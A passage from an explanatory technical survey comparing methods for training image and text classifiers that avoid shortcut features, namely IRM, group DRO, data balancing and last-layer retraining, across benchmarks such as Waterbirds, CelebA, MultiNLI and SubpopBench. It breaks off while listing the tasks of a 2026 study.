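Some IRM results also depend on details of training and testing that have little to do with the data. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, point out that most work on Colored MNIST copied the original code, which uses all 50,000 training images in every step. Reducing the batch to about 1,000 images raised IRMv1's accuracy from 67.1% to 68.3% and improved all six other IRM variants they tried. They think the randomness of small batches helps training escape poor solutions.

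Testing in a single environment can also produce a misleading ranking. In the usual test, where colour predicts the label correctly 10% of the time, a variant called IRM-Game came first, Fishr second and IRMv1 last. The order reversed in environments where colour was correct more than 60% of the time, as it would if IRM-Game and Fishr slightly favoured the label opposite to the one the colour indicated. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tested across 19 environments, with colour correct between 5% and 95% of the time, and IRMv1 had the highest average accuracy of the three. Its accuracy differed by 3.4 points between its best and worst environments, compared with 8.8 for IRM-Game and 90.7 for ERM.

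These corrections matter for ranking IRM variants, but they are small compared with IRMv1's 18-point lead over ERM on the same 19 environments. With small batches, IRMv1 also beat ERM by 21 and 23 points on two other image datasets with constructed shortcuts. On the more natural CelebA, VLCS and PACS datasets, the corrections did not give IRM a clear lead, and results ranged from 0.1 points above ERM to 1.0 below. On Colored MNIST, nearly every variant lost accuracy when the hidden layers had more than the original 390 units.

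### Conditions shared by the clear wins

IRM is less accurate than ERM where the shortcut works, so it beats ERM only if the shortcut becomes unreliable enough in use. Two of the text experiments allow a rough estimate of the threshold. In Dranker and colleagues' experiment with artificial markers, both methods' accuracy changed almost linearly with the marker's reliability, and the lines cross where the marker is right about 63% of the time. It was right 80% of the time in training, so a moderate decline would favour IRM. In the experiment with actors' names, IRM with the strong penalty is ahead only if the name is right in less than about 40% of the reviews that contain one, compared with over 90% in training.

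The tests that IRM won by 20 points or more have these conditions in common:

- The researchers knew the shortcut and made its reliability differ between the training environments, usually by 10 to 20 points.
- The core feature's link to the label was the same, or nearly the same, in every environment.
- The core feature did not predict the training labels perfectly, usually because the researchers had flipped some of them, so using the shortcut reduced the training loss.
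- The shortcut was simple and present in most or all of the examples.
- At test, the shortcut pointed to the wrong label most or all of the time.

Most of these wins also came from small networks or a linear classifier on frozen features, and in several cases the researchers chose the settings using test data in which the correlation was reversed. The first condition also weakens IRM's main selling point, which is that nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. A developer who can build such environments on purpose usually knows what the shortcut is, and may be able to label it and balance the groups directly.

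## Can simpler methods match group DRO?

Group DRO gives rare groups more weight than ERM does and adjusts that weight during training according to each group's loss. If the extra weight accounts for most of the benefit, a developer with group labels could balance the groups once and then train as usual. In the 2019 experiments, simple upweighting achieved most of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds and CelebA but none of it on MultiNLI.

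### Balancing the groups in advance

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the data. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting, the same method as upweighting in the 2019 comparison, keeps all the examples and draws from each group equally often. They also tried versions that balance only the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, and so need no labels for the shortcut during training.

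They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. The shortcut is the mention of an identity, such as a religion or a race, which occurs in 58% of the toxic training comments and 38% of the others. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each one five times, and chose the settings and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

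| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

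Group DRO has the highest average, but its whole lead comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as group reweighting and slightly less than group subsampling (82.2%). A significance test found a difference among these three methods only on MultiNLI. The other datasets show no sign that adjusting the weights during training works better than balancing the groups beforehand.

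ERM also scored much higher than in the 2019 comparison. On CelebA it reached 79.7% instead of 47.8%, which cut group DRO's lead from 41 points to 7. Tuning probably explains the difference, because Idrissi and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes as well as weight penalties and stopping times.

That tuning relied on group labels in the validation data, even for ERM. When the researchers chose models by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's average fell by 14.9 points to 65.6% and group subsampling's by 10.4 points to 68.4%. Both scores are below the 73.5% that ERM reached when group labels were used to choose the model. A developer who can add group labels to only the training set or the validation set would therefore probably do better to label the validation set.

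Subsampling is also faster, which leaves more time to try different settings. An epoch took a median of 5 minutes with group subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO.

### Why discarding data can work

Subsampling and upweighting both weight every group equally in the training loss, but they can produce very different models. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied this difference in overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example.

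They first trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, upweighting the rare groups. Average accuracy rose with width, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% for the narrowest network to below 40% for networks that fit the training data perfectly. They found the same pattern on Waterbirds, where they varied the size of a simpler classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network. A small model scored 73.4% on the worst group, and no model large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 57.6%.

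Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise, as Qiao and Low later did for label noise. Suppose the background matches the bird in 9,500 of 10,000 training images, and the bird is too blurred to recognise in 10% of the images in every group. To fit all the labels, a model that follows the background has to memorise the 500 images where the background doesn't match, while one that follows the bird has to memorise the 1,000 blurred images. Overparameterised models tend towards solutions that need less memorising, so they follow the background.

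Upweighting the 500 mismatched images doesn't change how many images the model must memorise, whether it follows the background or the bird. If we instead discard 9,000 of the matching images, leaving 500 of each kind, a model that follows the background must still memorise 500 images, but one that follows the bird now has to memorise only 100.

They proved a version of this argument for a linear model with one core feature, one shortcut and many pure noise features, which the model can use to memorise examples. As in the later theorem of Zhai and colleagues, upweighting doesn't change the final classifier, which is the one that fits the data with the smallest weights. The squared size of the weights needed to fit the data grows with the number of minority examples if the model relies on the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it relies on the core feature.

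The theorem guarantees an error of at least two thirds on the worst group, but only if the minority makes up no more than about one example in 2,000. In simulations with a minority of 10%, large models still misclassified about 55% of the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Larger models did worse only when the groups were unequal enough and the shortcut was a clearer signal than the core feature. With equal groups, large models did better than small ones.

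This suggests training a large model on balanced data, which worked on CelebA. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images scored 84.9% on the worst group. The best small network, trained on all the images with upweighting, scored 74.4%. Average accuracy was about 89% for both.

Idrissi and colleagues found a similar difference in pretrained networks. When they considered only models with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. In linear models trained without regularisation, removing examples can change the final classifier, whereas reweighting them cannot.

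### Upweighting can collapse during fine-tuning

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes either by drawing examples of the rare class more often or by giving those examples more weight in the loss. They fine-tuned until the loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. With both methods, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training to a level no better than without balancing.

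They attribute the collapse to overfitting. On CelebA, balancing the classes makes each blond image count 5.7 times as much as each non-blond one, so the network trains repeatedly on the same 1,387 images of blond men and seems to memorise them. Stopping training at the right moment appears to prevent the collapse.

Balancing the groups instead of the classes does not remove the problem. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues report in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that group reweighting on CelebA gave a worst-group accuracy of 84% with early stopping but 49% at the end of training. Group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training, also declined, from 91% with early stopping to 66% at the end.

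Class subsampling avoids this collapse, but it can shrink a minority group in the larger class. In Waterbirds, 184 of the 3,682 landbirds are on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 landbirds on water, and LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who are in the rarer class. Class subsampling keeps all of them and triples their share of the data, and it had the best worst-group accuracy there, at 74.1%. Idrissi and colleagues had recommended against class subsampling in general because of its low scores.

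As a compromise, the 2024 study proposes discarding only part of the larger class and balancing the rest by sampling. With twice as many landbirds as waterbirds, this scored 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. The researchers could also choose the ratio without group labels, because selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

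With suitable class balancing, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, including some that fit all the training data. The harm from model size that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 therefore depends on the pretraining and the balancing method, so developers do not need to choose a small network to protect rare groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

The methods described so far train the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes correcting only the final layer. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features. To score each class, the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

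They hypothesise that ERM learns features for both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight in the last layer. Suppose one feature is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and another is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. With weights of 1 and 1.5, a waterbird on land gets a score of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the model classifies it as a landbird. Reducing the background's weight to 0.2 raises the score to 0.8, which corrects the prediction without changing the features.

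The method, which they call deep feature reweighting, has these steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training data. This requires no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Compute the features of these examples and fit a new linear classifier to them by logistic regression. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
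5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples and average the resulting weights.

The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it using half of the validation data, then refitted the last layer on the full validation set. On Waterbirds, each balanced sample contains 532 images, 133 from each group.

The table compares the method with ERM and group DRO. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. The group DRO scores on the first three datasets are the same as those from 2019.

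| Dataset | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

Retraining a single layer came within a point of group DRO's worst-group accuracy or exceeded it on every dataset except MultiNLI. It also needed group labels only for the validation data, while group DRO needs them for the training data too.

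The comparison slightly favours retraining, because it fits the last layer to validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer works significantly less well when it reuses the network's training examples instead of held-out data.

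### Has ERM already learned the core feature?

To test their hypothesis, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds. They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training data | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
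| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land correctly classified 94% of the worst group once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The two cues therefore seem to compete in the final score, although both remain available in the features.

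But on Waterbirds, the high worst-group accuracy comes mostly from pretraining. These networks started from ImageNet weights. When Izmailov and colleagues kept the pretrained features fixed and fitted only a last layer to the balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. It rose to 92.9% when they trained the features on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer. Without pretraining, last-layer retraining reached only 56%. They conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a main test of whether a method learns good features.

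Better evidence comes from the images Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias, which show a digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues made the digit the shortcut and the vehicle the core feature, and also built easier versions with clothing or a second digit in place of the vehicle. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, refitting the last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as if the shortcut had never been there.

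When the shortcut always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting still achieved high accuracy with the second digit or the clothing, but not with the vehicles. ERM can therefore fail to learn a usable core feature when the shortcut is far simpler and always matches the label. A few counterexamples in the training data seem to be enough to prevent this, even if the model's predictions still follow the shortcut.

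### How much of group DRO's gain is in the last layer?

If group DRO produces better features than ERM, a network trained with group DRO should still have higher worst-group accuracy than one trained with ERM after both get a new last layer fitted to the same balanced data. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on the four usual benchmarks and on FMOW, a satellite image dataset whose groups are regions of the world. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining. The group DRO runs used early stopping.

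| Dataset | ERM, before | ERM, after | Group DRO, before | Group DRO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| CelebA | 44% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| MultiNLI | 67% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| CivilComments | 61% | 79% | 80% | 77% |
| FMOW | 31% | 42% | 33% | 43% |

Before last-layer retraining, group DRO was ahead of ERM by up to 47 points. After retraining, the two methods were never more than about two points apart. Retraining also failed to improve the best group DRO runs on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. On these datasets, group DRO therefore improves on ERM mostly by giving better weights to features that ERM also learns.

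On FMOW, however, group DRO alone gained only two points, while retraining gained about ten for either method. The validation images are from later years than the training images, so retraining may help by adapting the model to newer images as well as by balancing the regions.

In the same test, retraining the last layer also recovered most of the accuracy lost to long training. On CelebA without early stopping, it raised group DRO from 66% to 90% and group reweighting from 49% to 85%. The features still contained the information needed to recognise blond men, but the original last layer used it poorly.

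The choice of pretrained network made a larger difference than the choice between ERM and group DRO. With ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on more images, ERM followed by last-layer retraining reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. In most of the experiments, models with higher average accuracy after ERM also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. A developer who plans to retrain the last layer can therefore choose the network largely by its average accuracy after ERM.

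### Why retraining helps

Last-layer retraining uses data that the network has not yet fitted, and it also balances the groups. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, separated these two effects by balancing the held-out data in different ways. For comparison, they also trained a whole network on the combined training and held-out data, with balanced classes.

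| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM on all the data | 81.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 61.4% |
| Retraining, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 57.6% |
| Retraining, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Retraining, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

Without balancing, retraining was worse than class-balanced ERM on every dataset except Waterbirds. The Waterbirds validation set has half of each class on each background, so even an unbalanced sample breaks the link between bird and background. Balancing the classes was enough on CivilComments but not on CelebA, where men are only 6% of the blond people in the validation data. It changed nothing on MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size.

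One of LaBonte and colleagues' findings seemed to conflict with this pattern. They split the available data at random, trained a model on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes at both stages. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points, even though both parts had the same group imbalance. They called it a "free lunch" and left the explanation to later work.

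Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained why the method works. Late in training, the features of all the examples in a class can converge on the class average, which the majority group dominates. This doesn't happen to data the network hasn't seen, so retraining on such data might find a fairer boundary with a larger margin. Their measurements did not support this idea. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the standard number of training steps, and the retrained layer was still far from the largest-margin solution after ten times the usual number.

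They then varied the balance of the training data and the held-out data separately. In each, they set the size of the minority groups to between 5% and 100% of the majority groups, keeping the classes equal and the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out examples to ERM's training data. Retraining tended to beat ERM only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it did worse when the held-out data was less balanced. Retraining also scored close to an ERM model trained entirely on data with the held-out set's balance.

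This largely explains the gain from refitting a linear layer on fixed features. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline used class upsampling, which caused the collapse described above. Refitting the linear layer avoids that instability, so it recovered the lost accuracy. On Waterbirds, the held-out examples came from the better balanced validation set. Retraining never clearly improved on ERM when Hill and colleagues did no balancing and used held-out data as unbalanced as the training data.

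Balance may not be the full explanation. For a few combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation, and Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples selected could matter too. Still, someone who can collect only a limited number of group labels can use them on a small held-out set and get most of the benefit of balancing the entire training set.

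### What the simpler methods still need

All the methods that came close to group DRO use group labels. Group subsampling and group reweighting need them for the training data, and last-layer retraining needs them for the held-out data.

LaBonte and colleagues reduced this requirement with selective last-layer finetuning. The method compares an ERM model with a copy saved early in training, selects the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most, and finetunes the last layer on only those examples. The worst group makes up a larger share of these examples than of the held-out data as a whole. The method scored 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 70.7% on MultiNLI and 79.1% on CivilComments. These scores are close to those from retraining with balanced groups, except on CelebA and CivilComments, where they differ by about three points. The method used class labels for less than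 3% of the held-out data, in some cases only 20 examples, but they still used a small set of group labels to choose its settings.

The methods also need some minority examples, though a modest number can provide much of the improvement. Starting from a balanced held-out set, the same team replaced most of the worst group with other examples of the same class. With a quarter of the worst group left, retraining still achieved, on average, 67% of its full improvement over ERM. On Waterbirds, however, the smallest fractions tested left fewer than ten worst-group examples, and the results became erratic.

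Balancing the data cannot supply a group that is missing. In the chest-drain data, drain labels exist only for patients with a collapsed lung, so there is no labelled group of healthy patients with drains to balance against. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to all the validation data instead, and the lowest AUC for any patient group rose only from 0.69 to 0.72.

Finally, refitting the last layer works only if the network has already learned useful features. ImageNet classifiers tend to judge an object by its texture more than its shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on stylised pictures in which texture was no longer informative, and the figure rose to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on the stylised pictures followed the shape 81.4% of the time, so much of the preference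 for texture lies in the features, which refitting the last layer doesn't change.

### Where group DRO keeps an edge

MultiNLI is the only benchmark where group DRO consistently beats simple balancing. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because so few examples contain the shortcut. Every Waterbirds image has a background, but only 7% of MultiNLI training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn a good deal about the sentences to classify the other 93%.

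Balancing the groups raises the share of pairs with a negation word from 7% to 50%. Group subsampling does this by discarding more than 95% of the data, leaving 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Reweighting has a similar effect in a short training run, because the model sees the rare pairs repeatedly and many of the common ones not at all. Both methods remove a mild shortcut, but the model loses much of what it could have learned about language. Group DRO, by contrast, can give a rare group extra weight only while that group's loss is high.

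Idrissi and colleagues chose a pair of sentences to illustrate the difference. In one, the narrator examines some coffee cups while remembering who had brought the coffee. In the other, he has forgotten who prepared it. The contradiction depends on the word "remembering". Group DRO correctly classified the pair as a contradiction, while the models trained on balanced groups did not.

Last-layer retraining comes closer to group DRO on MultiNLI than balancing methods do, probably because its features are still learned from all the sentence pairs. Group DRO beat group reweighting, the best balancing method, by 8.4 points, but it beat last-layer retraining by only 3.0 points in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. Its lead over last-layer retraining was about one point in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, although their group DRO model scored roughly four points lower than the original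 did in 2019.

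## Does the ranking of methods hold from one benchmark to another?

Group DRO clearly beats simple balancing on MultiNLI but not on Waterbirds or CelebA, so a developer who relies on only one benchmark could easily pick the wrong method for their own data. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how widely such results hold. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, compares 20 methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They trained more than 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations and then retrained the best one with three random seeds.

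### Four kinds of shift

In all 12 datasets, the mix of groups changes between training and test, but for different reasons. To separate them, Yang and colleagues treat each input as a set of core features plus an attribute $a$, such as the background or a patient's gender. The probability of a label $y$ is then a product of three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \times \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \times P(y)$$

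If the bird in a Waterbirds picture is too blurred to give any evidence, the first factor is 1. The last factor is 23%, the share of waterbirds in the training set. The middle factor is about 3.7, because a water background is about 3.7 times as common among waterbirds as in the training set overall. This raises the probability of "waterbird" from 23% to 85%. At test, half of each class is on each background, so the middle factor is 1 and the background should have no influence.

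The middle factor causes problems when an attribute is correlated with the label (spurious correlation) or when some attribute values are much rarer than others (attribute imbalance). The last factor causes problems when some classes are rare (class imbalance). The fourth kind of shift, attribute generalisation, occurs when the test data contain attribute values that are missing from the training data.

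The methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy under only two of these four kinds of shift, spurious correlations and class imbalance. They gained little under attribute imbalance and nothing under attribute generalisation. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues balanced the data used to train either the network's features or its final classifier. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points under attribute generalisation. The success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of shift.

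The examples in a group can also differ between training and test while keeping the same label and shortcut value. In a 2025 experiment by Jo and colleagues, CelebA's blond men wore glasses only in the test set, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by about 30 points. A benchmark whose minority examples stay the same from training to test can therefore overstate how robust group DRO is.

### ERM, IRM and group DRO across 12 datasets

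The table gives worst-group accuracy from the part of *Change is Hard* in which every method had access to group labels. The researchers chose these models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set (oracle selection).

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 63.0% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 82.6% | 83.0% | 85.6% |
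| CivilComments | 63.7% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 63.6% | 76.0% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 50.2% | 34.4% | 74.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.9% | 67.7% | 74.4% |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays from two hospitals) | 0.0% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 18.7% | 22.5% | 72.6% |
| NICO++ (60 classes in six contexts) | 37.6% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| ImageNetBG (swapped backgrounds) | 81.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
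| Living17 (unfamiliar subtypes of animals) | 8.7% | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Average | 50.8% | 50.9% | 63.9% |

Group DRO beat ERM by 13 points on average, and IRM did no better than ERM even with oracle selection. IRM's two largest leads over ERM, on CXRMultisite and Waterbirds, are close in size to the variation between runs, while its 16-point deficit on CheXpert is much larger than that variation. Group DRO's lead disappeared on the last three datasets, which test attribute generalisation.

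The summary table in *Change is Hard* gives different averages: 62.0% for ERM, 60.8% for IRM and 69.6% for group DRO. Its figures for MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17 don't match the worst-group scores in the detailed tables, so the averages mix different measures. Simple reweighting is ahead of group DRO by 1.2 points in the summary table, but group DRO is ahead by 0.3 when worst-group accuracy is used for every dataset. Both differences are too small to justify choosing one method over the other.

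When neither the training nor the validation data have group labels, methods that balance groups can balance only the classes. Yang and colleagues report an average of 64.5% for this version of group DRO, 59.9% for ERM and 66.2% for last-layer retraining, the highest average. These averages seem to mix measures in the same way. IRM is missing from this comparison because it needs group labels for training.

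### Some of the gains come from balancing the classes

Several of group DRO's largest gains have little to do with shortcuts. In CheXpert and MIMICNotes, the recorded attributes are almost unrelated to the label, but about 90% of the examples belong to one class. Balanced softmax, which corrects only for class sizes, scored 75.4% on CheXpert and 73.1% on MIMICNotes, slightly above group DRO on both. Group labels matter most when the minority group is not simply part of a rare class. Group DRO beat balanced softmax on CelebA (89.0% against 83.3%) and on MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size (76.0% against 66.9%).

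CXRMultisite contains a hospital shortcut, but a comparison of methods on it also depends heavily on how each one handles a very rare class. The task is to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital while 90% of the healthy patients come from the other. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0.0%, but its average accuracy of 98.3% and its accuracy of exactly 50% when both classes count equally show that it classified every patient as healthy. A model that relied on the hospital would have labelled some patients as ill. ERM still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.93, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the cases.

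### The measure can reverse the order

The ranking can also change when the data stay the same. These are the results for CheXpert, again with group labels and oracle selection:

| Measure | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 50.2% | 34.4% | 74.5% |
| Average accuracy | 86.9% | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Lowest precision of any class | 37.6% | 46.5% | 28.3% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 8.6% | 4.4% | 21.1% |

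Group DRO is best on the first measure and worst on the other three, and IRM is the reverse. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, so more than 70% of group DRO's predictions were wrong for the class where its precision was lowest. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision on several datasets and warn against judging a model by worst-group accuracy alone, especially in medical diagnosis.

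### Choosing a model by its worst class

Most developers have no group labels, even for validation. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires only class labels. They compared this rule with an oracle that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Across the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 2.4 points lower with the worst-class rule than with the oracle, and 10.2 points lower when models were chosen by overall accuracy. On CheXpert, the gap was 0.4 points for the worst-class rule and 30.9 points for overall accuracy.

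The rule works well when the worst group belongs to a rare class, because a model can't score well on that class if it misclassifies much of it. It also works well on Waterbirds, because the validation set is balanced and a model that relies on the background does badly on both classes.

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy would work much less well if two classes were equally common and a shortcut were right for 98% of the examples in each in the validation data. A model that relied entirely on the shortcut would score 98% on its worst class while getting every exception wrong. The average loss of 2.4 points is encouraging, but a developer who suspects a strong shortcut that works equally well for both classes should still label some validation examples by group.

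### How far the benchmarks disagree

Bell and colleagues used the published SubpopBench scores to measure how similarly the same methods perform on two benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. They found similar disagreement among the WILDS datasets.

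Last-layer retraining's result on NICO++ depended on whether it balanced groups or only classes. When it used group labels to balance the groups, it scored 23.7% on the worst group, and its average accuracy was about nine points below ERM's. When it balanced only the classes, it scored 38.0% on the worst group, the highest of any method tested without group labels. NICO++ has up to 360 combinations of class and context, so balancing by group probably left too few examples of each class to fit a good final layer.

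Some of the disagreement must also be noise. Each combination in NICO++ has 50 test images, so the measured accuracy on a group with a true accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about seven points. That is larger than the typical spread between methods on this dataset, 5.8 points. All the methods are tested on the same images, which cancels part of the error, but a ranking based on the worst of several hundred small groups is still unstable.

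Differences in tuning can make studies' results differ even on a single dataset. On Waterbirds, group DRO led ERM by 28 points in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison with upweighting, 22 in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, 10 in SubpopBench and 2 in Idrissi and colleagues' study. SubpopBench's search covered learning rates, batch sizes and group DRO's step size but not the strong weight penalties that had originally helped group DRO, which may be why group DRO scored only 78.6% there. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM unusually well. Bell and colleagues note that two other benchmark studies, DomainBed and SpuCo (Joshi and colleagues, 2023), also found ERM surprisingly robust after enough tuning.

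### Which benchmarks measure reliance on a shortcut?

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM must do worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies. Finally, the benchmark should agree most closely with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To decide which problems are similar, they estimate how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They train one model with ERM and another with reweighted groups, then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

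$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a great deal. $K$ reflects both how often the shortcut and label occur together and how easily the model can learn each feature. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds had the same $K$ as the original, 1.32. CelebA had the highest value, 2.39, while NICO++ had −0.47. Waterbirds and NICO++, the two datasets whose results differ most visibly, therefore appear to test different things.

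ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. MultiNLI met the first two but failed the third, because its agreement with other benchmarks did not depend on how similar their $K$ values were. This failure matters because MultiNLI provides the best evidence that group DRO outperforms simple balancing.

There are two reasons to doubt the verdict on MultiNLI. First, Bell and colleagues caution that $K$ values from the image network and the language model aren't comparable, yet the suite has only one other text dataset, so the test must have relied on image datasets. Second, reweighting works unusually badly on MultiNLI, which could lower $K$ even if a shortcut is present. But they report almost identical results when they calculate $K$ with group DRO, which makes this second explanation less likely.

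Bell and colleagues recommend that developers calculate $K$ for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest value. They tested this advice on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the developer's new problem, and compared it with two simpler policies. One was to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The other was to use the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks alone, which was resampling the groups equally.

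The closest-benchmark rule gave the best or joint-best result on five of the eight datasets. But most of its wins were small, and on MetaShift the method it selected scored 7.7 points lower than resampling. Average worst-group accuracy across the eight datasets was 72.3% for resampling, 71.8% for the closest-benchmark rule and 71.5% for group DRO. These results are weak evidence for the rule, but fairly good evidence for using any of the standard balancing methods. Bell and colleagues also found that group DRO, reweighting, resampling and retraining the classifier on balanced classes were all accurate and consistent across benchmarks.

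### Eight minority examples

Standard benchmarks usually provide dozens or hundreds of minority examples, which a hospital studying a rare condition may not have. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison under much harsher conditions. They used five image tasks:

- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: is the person in a CelebA portrait smiling? The shortcut is the opacity of a watermark that the researchers added.
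- Blond: is the person blond? The shortcut is gender.
- Camelyon17: does a tissue image show cancer? The shortcut is the colour cast of the hospital's images.
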